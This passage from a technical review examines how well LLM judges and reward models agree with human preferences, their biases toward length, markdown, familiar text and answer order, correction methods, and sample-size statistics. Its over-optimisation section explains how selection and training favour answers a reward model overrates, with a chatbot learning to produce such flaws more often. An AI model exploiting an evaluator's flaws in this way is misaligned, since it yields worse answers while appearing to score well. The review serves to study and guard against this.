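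We can't tell from the votes whether people liked length itself, since a longer answer is often more complete. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate length from completeness for five LLM judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was the other cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one 88% to 100% of the time.

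On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the original, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the original by 12 points and GPT-4o by 4, but with so few pairs these two gaps could be chance. Since GPT-4o showed no clear preference for padding, its preference for longer answers on PPE may partly be a preference for complete ones.

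*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which tests both reward models and LLM judges. The researchers started with human-labelled pairs. A language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained a feature, such as extra length, and the better one lost it. The researchers then dropped any pair on which a strong judge no longer chose the better answer. The table shows how many of each evaluator's correct verdicts became wrong after the change. To test the effect of order, the researchers showed the better answer second instead of first.

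| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, judge | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini, judge | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, judge | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2, judge | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 (2024) | 22.2% | 46.8% | – |
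| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 15.5% | 20.4% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 12.5% | 22.2% | – |

Training on preferences seems to make a model less easily misled by length. Qwen3-8B lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts to length as a prompted judge, while the Skywork reward model built on it lost 12.5%. Formatting misled the two about equally. Losses from formatting fell by more than half between the 2024 and 2025 Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B, probably because the training data was better.

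These percentages exaggerate the bias of the best evaluators, because rewriting an answer also changes some verdicts at random. Across the nine features that apply to it, the newer Llama-based Skywork model changed 288 verdicts from correct to wrong and 243 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested on twelve features, the corresponding counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by 21.5 points. These net figures probably understate the bias, though, because the researchers kept only rewritten pairs that a strong judge still got right.

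Total likelihood favors shorter answers, because every extra token lowers it. A 200-token answer would need a geometric mean token probability above about 0.71 to beat a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Perplexity removes this penalty but can still favor longer answers, because later tokens are often easier to predict once an answer has established its topic and wording.

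### Formatting and tone

Soumik also paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. The judges chose markdown more often than prose, by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for GPT-4o.

People don't seem to share most of this preference. Two annotators compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. With 60 human judgements, the margin of error is at least 12 points, but the true human rate is still very unlikely to be near 97%.

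The researchers behind *Auditing the Judge*, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looked for biases without starting from a list of suspects. They used cases where judges and people disagreed to find features that attract judges but not people. They then took cases where the two agreed, rewrote answers to add one feature at a time and recorded how the judges' decisions shifted. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the November 2026 version drew on 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement from five public datasets. It reports these average reversal rates:

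| Feature added to an answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

For GPT-4o, the list format reversed 39.4% of verdicts, and a separate test that changed the length of answers reversed 36.6%. These results may be compatible with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o was nearly neutral about both markdown and padding. A comprehensive list differs from prose in more than its markup, since it can make an answer look more thorough. A reversal rate also includes verdicts on close pairs that almost any rewriting would have changed.

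No comparable test seems to exist for perplexity. A scoring model tuned for chat writes headings and bullet points itself, so it probably assigns them low perplexity and would favour them too, though a model trained only on ordinary web text might not.

### Familiar text and language

Familiar wording lowers an answer's perplexity and can also, less directly, influence a judge. A judge shows self-preference if it favours text from its own model more than people do. The comparison with people is needed because a strong model's answers may actually be better.

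Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models tend to favour their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues then found signs of a more general bias towards text with low perplexity (both findings are described in *Fairness or Fluency?* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). If that is right, a judge favours its own answers because it assigns their wording a high probability, and it would also favour another model's answer in the same style.

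More capable judges still seem to favour their own answers. According to Soumik's summary, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found no strong relationship between a judge's capability and its self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability can increase self-preference. However, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. A reward model that outputs a single score doesn't write answers, but it can learn a language model's preferences if that model chose the winners in its training data.

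If judges favour familiar text, they might favour English for the same reason. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. When only one of the answers was in English, the researchers compared each judge's accuracy when the correct answer was the English one with its accuracy when the incorrect answer was. A judge with no language bias would be equally accurate in both cases.

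Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but the results varied by judge when the question was in another language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for many languages, almost always favoured the other language. The labels mark correct answers, so the test doesn't measure whether people share these preferences. Someone who asks a question in English may well want an English answer.

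Perplexity explained only a small part of the bias. The strength of a judge's preference for one answer had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the gap between the two answers' perplexities, so answers with lower perplexity did somewhat better. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even this may overstate the influence of familiarity, because a judge that can identify the correct answer will tend both to choose it and to give it a low perplexity. M-Prometheus-14B was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the perplexity gap was the same, so something about the language itself affected the choice.

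Most human votes compare two answers in the same language, so this bias has less effect on them. On the PPE votes, GPT-4o agreed with people about equally often in English and in other languages, though the most common of those other languages were Chinese and Russian. In the tests by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and one of the Qwen3 models did little better than chance.

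### Order

Order can't affect single-score reward models, likelihood or perplexity, which score each answer separately. It can affect a judge that reads both answers together.

Soumik measured position bias by showing judges two identical answers. For each of the five judges, the share of verdicts for the first answer exceeded the share for the second by at most four percentage points. That bias is very small, but identical answers are an easy case because a judge can detect the match and declare a tie. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, another 2026 test, in which eight of nine judges tended to choose the first answer regardless of content.

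Order matters more when the answers differ. On JudgeBiasBench, Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4% of pairs when the better answer came first, but 45.8% of those verdicts became wrong when the better answer came second, so the model was right in both orders on only 47% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 was right on fewer pairs when the better answer came first (78.4%), but was right in both orders on 72%. Testing a judge in only one order can therefore overstate its accuracy if the better answer usually comes first.

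Human voters on Arena also favour the answer on the left. If a judge sees the answers in the same order and favours the first, the shared bias slightly raises agreement between the two. Randomising the order for the judge removes this effect.

### Failing to see a trait or giving it a different weight

A judge can disagree with people because it fails to detect something about an answer, such as a factual error, or because it detects the same things they do but weights them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes using 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. They had 21 judges choose the better answer overall and, in separate prompts, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or correctness.

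Judges often agreed about the attributes even when they chose different winners. After the researchers set aside two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on an attribute 91.9% of the time when they chose the same winner and 85.9% of the time when they didn't. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workouts. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the first more insightful. They apparently disagreed about whether insight or specificity mattered more.

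These figures somewhat overstate the judges' agreement, because they include only attribute verdicts that stayed the same in both orders. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy in only 64.2% of cases and about whether the final answer was correct in 66.0%, so they seem to judge style similarly but often differ about facts.

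People showed a similar pattern in a small study. Seven raters judged 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. The raters agreed with one another on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers picked the cases by hand and tested only two or three attributes for each, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.

To estimate what each judge cares about, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its overall choice from its attribute verdicts:

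P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d shows which answer has more of an attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, b is a constant and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the workout example, if specificity has a weight of 1.0, insight has a weight of 0.6 and nothing else differs, the more specific answer leads by 0.4 and has a 60% chance of winning. If the two weights were swapped, the more insightful answer would have the 60% chance.

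The fitted weights differed between judges but were stable for each one. Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. The right weight also depends on whose choices a judge is meant to predict. The wordier answer tended to win in the Nectar dataset, where a language model chose the winners, and to lose in PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so a fixed penalty for length would help on the PPE pairs and hurt on Nectar.

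### What corrections achieve and cost

Soumik tested several changes to the judge's instructions on two sets of pairs. One was 400 human votes sampled from MT-Bench, with ties counted as a third verdict. The other was 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. The table gives the range of changes across the five judges, in percentage points.

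| Correction | Judgements per pair | MT-Bench votes | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders, record a conflict as a tie | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five criteria | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| All three together | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, mostly because of how ties are scored. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as an error, even when one of the two verdicts was right. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice because it never lowered a score, but only Claude Sonnet 4 gained much from it. It makes each judgement longer but doesn't require a second one.

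The combined method raised Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench votes by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown also grew, from 68 points to 73. Reasoning alone reduced that preference to 49 points, still far more than the annotators showed. None of the methods consistently reduced length bias.

Jeong, Park and colleagues found in *The Comparative Trap* that judges favour wordy answers and an authoritative tone less when they grade each answer separately than when they compare two directly. However, separate grading leaves more pairs tied.

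Some corrections adjust the verdict afterwards. The method in *Auditing the Judge* estimates how much each feature shifts a judge's choices and subtracts that effect, without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, it corrected about 31.8% of the preference changes caused by bias. It requires first measuring each judge's biases by rewriting answers and collecting new verdicts.

Retraining works for reward models as well as judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer has the misleading feature, so that the feature stops predicting the winner. They report that this reduced bias and largely preserved general accuracy. Retraining requires access to the model's weights and a list of features to correct, and it could lower agreement with votes if voters like one of those features.

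Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights for them from labelled pairs. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs from the same 17 datasets, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was 4.0 points without RM-Bench, where clear differences in style made the labels unusually easy to predict. Only nine of the datasets contain human preferences, and the rest have labels from language models or benchmarks, so the average doesn't measure agreement with people.

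The method can work with few labels. The table compares it with fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself. "256 labels" means up to 256 from each dataset, and "all labels" means about 35,000 in total.

| Judge | No correction | New weights, 256 labels | Fine-tuning, 256 labels | New weights, all labels | Fine-tuning, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
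| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

New weights did better than fine-tuning for all four judges when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four with all the labels. With only 32 labels per dataset, new weights slightly lowered two judges' agreement.

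The main drawback is the amount of computation. Asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 judgements per pair. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights reduced this to 12 and kept most of the gain for all four judges. For Qwen3.5-9B, agreement rose by 4.2 points with six attributes and 4.8 with all 87. But Cao and colleagues chose those six after fitting all 87 on the full training data, so anyone who repeats the method on a new kind of vote would have to run all 87 first.

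## Does the best agreement on pairs give the best rankings, selections and training?

The signal that agrees best with people on pairs doesn't always give the best rankings, selections or training. One reward model disagreed with people on more than four pairs in ten and still put 20 chatbots in almost the right order. But when researchers used the same reward model to train a chatbot, voters liked the result no better than the original. A signal can be good for ranking and poor for selection and training because a ranking depends on differences between models, while selection and training usually depend on differences between one model's answers to the same prompt.

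### Ranking whole models

The PPE data record which of 20 models wrote each answer, so Frick and colleagues could rank the models by human votes and, separately, by each signal's choices.

| Signal (2024) | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version), judge | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |
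| Athene-RM-70B, reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-4-340B, reward model | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, reward model | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |

The length rule matched more votes than Skywork did but ranked the models far worse. The rule's errors consistently favour models that write long answers, so extra comparisons only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Its margins of error separated 76% of model pairs, compared with 69% for Skywork.

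Random errors average out over many pairs, but that can't fully explain Skywork's result. If its errors had been spread evenly, a model that people preferred 60% of the time would have won only 0.6×0.566 + 0.4×0.434 = 51% of Skywork's comparisons. With about 1,000 decisive votes per model, the margin of error is about three points, so noise would have hidden most of the gaps between models.

More likely, Skywork's scores reflected which model was generally better, but not why a voter sometimes preferred the weaker model's answer. Suppose the stronger model in each pair wins 65% of the votes. A signal that picks the stronger model's answer 72% of the time, and has no other information about the vote, agrees with people on 0.72×0.65 + 0.28×0.35 = 56.6% of pairs. It also gives the stronger model a 72% win rate instead of 65%, which makes the two models easier to rank.

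Other judges exaggerate leads too. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested eight reward models and ten general models, with each general model prompted as a judge in four ways. The judges scored answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts, and the paper compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Where people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. More decisive judges generally produced rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's (a correlation of 0.55). Judges that overrated or underrated particular systems generally produced worse rankings (−0.56). For example, people ranked an older version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

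Reward models and judges ranked systems about equally well. Gera and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of the pairs correctly. The best reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 0.82, and the tenth-best signal scored 0.78. The judge's prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score usually worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed model's answer, except with GPT-4o.

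Such high correlations are easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also measured agreement with the human order on only the pairs of systems whose Arena ratings were close but clearly different, and found that it fell sharply. Developers often face this harder task because they compare successive versions of the same model.

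Newer judges still have this problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges reassess 4,000 decisive Arena votes from 2025 on nine leading models. In 23 pairs of models, one model had a clear lead in the human votes. The last column below shows how many of these pairs each judge failed to order reliably with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs not settled |
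|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |

With 25 verdicts, Flash-Lite and Haiku settled 22 of the 23 pairs, while 25 human votes settled 15. When these two judges were right about which model people preferred, their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. The other three judges had consistent biases that more verdicts didn't remove. Luna, for instance, scored Anthropic's models about 25 percentage points higher on average than voters did.

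Larger models weren't closer to the voters, since Haiku beat both larger Anthropic models. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. They also ran Luna with reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor result.

In this study, unlike in Skywork's case, agreement on single votes was a good guide to ranking. Judges with higher agreement always ranked the models at least as well as judges with lower agreement. But nine models are too few to measure ranking ability precisely.

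The reliability of judges' rankings also depends on the task, and is lower for matters of taste than for questions with known correct answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt ranked models by LLM judges' comparisons of their answers on five benchmarks with known correct answers. These rankings had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.79 with rankings by accuracy, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in about 60% of pairs. Rankings based only on those pairs still had a tau of 0.68, perhaps because models that are right more often also write in a way that judges like. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that judges' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels.

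### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A judge can score well on an ordinary accuracy check and still be poor at selecting the best of these answers.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores, which might seem good enough to use. The test then measured how much of the possible improvement the judge's choices captured:

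Share of gain = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − average quality of a random choice)

The result was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation can mislead. Suppose two answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.4 and 0.3. A judge gives the first pair 0.8 and 0.9, and the second pair 0.3 and 0.4. It picks the worse answer both times, yet the correlation across all four answers is 0.92, because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy question higher. That doesn't help with best-of-n selection, which only compares answers to the same question.

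In the real data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from its four scores removed this variation and lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.27. Ties also made selection harder. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and the choice between them was then random. Reward models largely avoid this problem because their scores are continuous.

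Including an obviously bad answer can make a judge look much better. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to the candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing between the other answers.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly helped a lot in one test. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share of gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included the deliberately bad answer, which raised both gain figures. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs:

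| Judge | Prompts | Gain from separate scores | Gain from comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the prompts or reference scores probably differed. It is therefore unclear whether direct comparison is better for choosing among four answers.

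The overall correlation isn't useless, though. Five judges also scored answers to a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

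Ranking these judges by overall correlation gave the right order, while ranking them by correlation within prompts swapped two of them. The overall correlation was misleading mainly about how much a judge would help. The reference scores came with the dataset, and the study did not check them against human votes, so the gains may not match what people would notice.

### Training a model

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a chatbot with it and ask people whether the chatbot improved. Frick and colleagues did this in 2024 with nine reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they built a training set that labeled the answer it scored highest for each prompt as preferred and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer as rejected. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with DPO.

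They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside the original and two other Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes. The table compares each copy's Arena score with its reward model's results on PPE.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation | Trained copy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
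| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The scores have margins of error of about 10 points. Four copies were clearly better than the original, and the other five were statistically indistinguishable from it. The best copy led the original by 38 points, so it would win only about 55% of decisive votes against it.

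Of the measures based on human votes, pairwise agreement best predicted the Arena scores. Its correlation with them, calculated from the table, is about 0.71, compared with about −0.05 for rank correlation. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B shows why a reward model that ranks models well can still be poor for training. All 16 answers to a prompt came from the same model, so being able to tell which models are generally better didn't help in choosing between the answers.

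This is useful evidence for testing agreement on pairs, but with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Any advantage the Athene models may have on Arena votes would also have helped them here, because both the test votes and the final votes came from Arena.

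The experiment also used one small base model and one offline training method, in which the model generates all the training answers before training starts. Frick and colleagues caution that other methods may need different qualities in a reward model. Still, RewardBench was a worse guide, since higher scores on it went with lower Arena scores among these reward models.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

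Online training also requires a numerical reward for each new answer the chatbot writes. A conventional reward model produces this number directly, but developers have to convert a generative reward model's verdict into one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained generative and conventional reward models on the same 40,500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The generative models also learned from the annotators' written reasons. They were clearly better at picking the right answer on two tests, but their advantage shrank when the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots. Chatbots trained with the 3-billion-parameter generative model scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for those trained with the conventional model of the same size.

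The usual method compares each new answer with a reference answer and uses the judge's probability for the verdict "new answer is better" as the reward. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, this probability is often close to 0 or 1. If six of eight new answers beat the reference, all six may receive a reward of nearly 1, even if one is excellent and the others are barely adequate. Training would then reinforce all six about equally.

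The proposed fix, ranking-based reward construction, counts wins instead of using the probabilities. One version compares each new answer with the other new answers to the same prompt. The other compares it with a fixed set of "anchor" answers written by a reference model. An answer that beats seven of eight anchors gets a higher reward than one that beats five, so the rewards reflect how good each answer is, not only whether it beats a single reference.

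The table gives results for chatbots trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-billion-parameter reward models. These chatbots reasoned before answering.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (starting model) | 27.4% | 46.6 | 38.8% |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% |
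| Generative, wins against other new answers | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% |
| The same, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% |

Counting wins improved results on AlpacaEval 2, WildBench and MATH-500. The first two use LLM judges, so part of the gain there could come from the judges and the reward model favouring the same kinds of answers. That can't explain the gain on MATH-500, where the maths problems have known answers. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people would prefer the trained chatbots.

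The method also needs many more judgements. Comparing each of 16 new answers with eight anchors takes 128 judgements, while comparing every pair of new answers takes 120. Anchors therefore save work only when there are few of them.

### Over-optimisation

Every imperfect signal scores some answers too high, and both selection and training favour the answers with the highest scores. Over-optimisation happens when raising the score lowers the answers' real quality.

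Suppose one answer in 50 contains a flaw that a reward model scores as exceptionally good. If a developer samples four answers to each prompt, the reward model will choose a flawed one for about 8% of prompts. With 32 samples, it will do so for about 48%. More samples also make it likelier that a very good answer is available, so quality may improve at first and then fall. Frick and colleagues saw this on a set of programming problems, where many reward models eventually began to select correct programs less often as the number of samples grew.

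If such a flaw appears in one answer in 50, it affects only about 4% of randomly chosen pairs, so a reward model could agree with people on most pairs and still fail badly when a developer uses it to select from many answers. Training can make the problem worse, because the chatbot learns to produce the flaw more often. This may be why, in the experiment with nine reward models, a reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt tended to predict the trained chatbot's success better than its average performance did.

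Online training carries more of this risk than the offline method in that experiment, because the chatbot can keep producing new answers that the reward model overrates. Developers commonly limit the risk by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty in the derivation of DPO. A larger penalty keeps the chatbot closer to the kinds of answers it wrote before training, but also limits how much it can improve.

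## How should an evaluator be chosen and checked?

To choose an evaluator, a developer should collect votes on several hundred pairs from the people whose preferences matter, then test every candidate on the same pairs. About 740 pairs are enough to measure agreement to within five percentage points, but telling two good candidates apart can take thousands. Sending some pairs from a reward model to a judge can improve accuracy at moderate cost. Adding more judges often helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes.

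### Building the test set

No evaluator can match the preferences of two groups that disagree, so the first decision is whose preferences it has to predict. For a cooking assistant, home cooks might prefer an answer that recommends a six-minute egg, while a food-safety specialist might prefer one that mentions the risk of runny yolks.

Which pairs to collect depends on how the evaluator will be used. If it will choose among one model's answers or help train that model, both answers in each pair should come from that model. If it will rank models, the pairs should contain answers from the models being ranked, including some models of similar quality.

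The prompts should be a random sample of what real users ask. Voters should see the answers in random order, without the models' names, and be able to choose a tie. Ideally, at least three people vote on every pair, so that the votes also show how often people agree. If that costs too much, three votes on about 100 pairs and one on each of the others still give a rough estimate of agreement. Keeping some votes back for a final test also helps, because a developer who tries 20 judge prompts and reports the best score on the same votes will overstate how good that prompt is.

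Three simple baselines belong in every test:

- **Random choice** tests the scoring code. On 738 pairs without ties, a result outside roughly 46% to 54% probably means a bug.
- **Always the longer answer** beat several reward models on the PPE votes, so a candidate that can't beat it has little to offer.
- **Perplexity** needs only one open model, which should score both answers.

An overall score can hide a failure on one kind of prompt or one group of users, so results need checking by language, topic and voter group, and separately on pairs where the shorter answer won. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google also recommends running a judge several times on the same answers, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric, and correcting agreement for chance. If 90 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with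 reviewers on 90% of them but catches no errors, and its Cohen's kappa is 0. Pairwise tests that randomize the order of the two answers largely avoid this problem, because a judge that always picks the first answer scores only about 50%.

### How many pairs?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of pairs:

K ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured agreement, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and Li calculates these sample sizes:

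| Margin of error | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 185 |
| ±5 points | 738 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 |

The formula is conservative because it holds for any true agreement rate. If agreement is near 70%, the usual normal approximation gives about 320 pairs for a margin of error of ±5 points and 2,020 for ±2.

Testing several candidates requires more pairs, because each one could get a misleading score. With ten candidates, keeping every score within five points of its true value at 95% confidence means dividing δ by ten, which raises the requirement to 1,199 pairs. Scores on subsets are much less precise. If 738 pairs split evenly into ten topics, each topic has about 74 pairs and a margin of 16 points, so it is better to pick two or three important subsets in advance and collect extra votes for them.

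The formula also assumes independent pairs. Ten pairs built from answers to one prompt give less information than ten pairs from different prompts. Li notes that the bound doesn't cover noisy labels, unrepresentative pairs, test data that leaked into training, or repeated use of the same benchmark, and more pairs of the same kind won't fix any of these.

### Comparing two evaluators

Suppose a judge and a reward model each choose between the answers in the same 1,000 pairs, with these results:

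| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 600 | 90 |
| **Judge wrong** | 70 | 240 |

The judge agrees with people on 69% of pairs and the reward model on 67%. The 840 pairs on which both are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to this gap. If the two were equally good, the other 160 pairs should split about evenly between them. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

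z = (90 − 70) / √(90 + 70) = 20/√160 ≈ 1.6

A difference conventionally counts as statistically significant when z is at least 1.96. Two equally good evaluators would produce a gap at least as large as the judge's about 11% of the time, so its lead could be due to chance.

Testing the evaluators on the same pairs makes the test much more sensitive. If these proportions held, a two-point lead would reach 1.96 with about 1,540 shared pairs, or with about 4,200 pairs per evaluator if each had separate pairs. With 1,540 shared pairs, the test would detect a true lead of this size only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,100 shared pairs.

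A developer can run that larger test with fewer human votes. When two evaluators choose the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a human vote on that pair can't change the gap between them. The developer can run both evaluators on 3,100 pairs without votes and ask people to judge only the pairs on which the evaluators differ, about 500. This measures the difference between the evaluators' rates of agreement with people, but measuring either evaluator's overall agreement still requires votes on a random sample of pairs.

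### Can the evaluator replace a person?

Whether 69% agreement with human preferences is excellent or poor depends on how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the others gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the absent annotator.
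2. Calculate how often the judge matched the others at least as well as the annotator did, and how often the annotator matched them at least as well as the judge did. Draws count for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance, ε, from the annotator's figure, and test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

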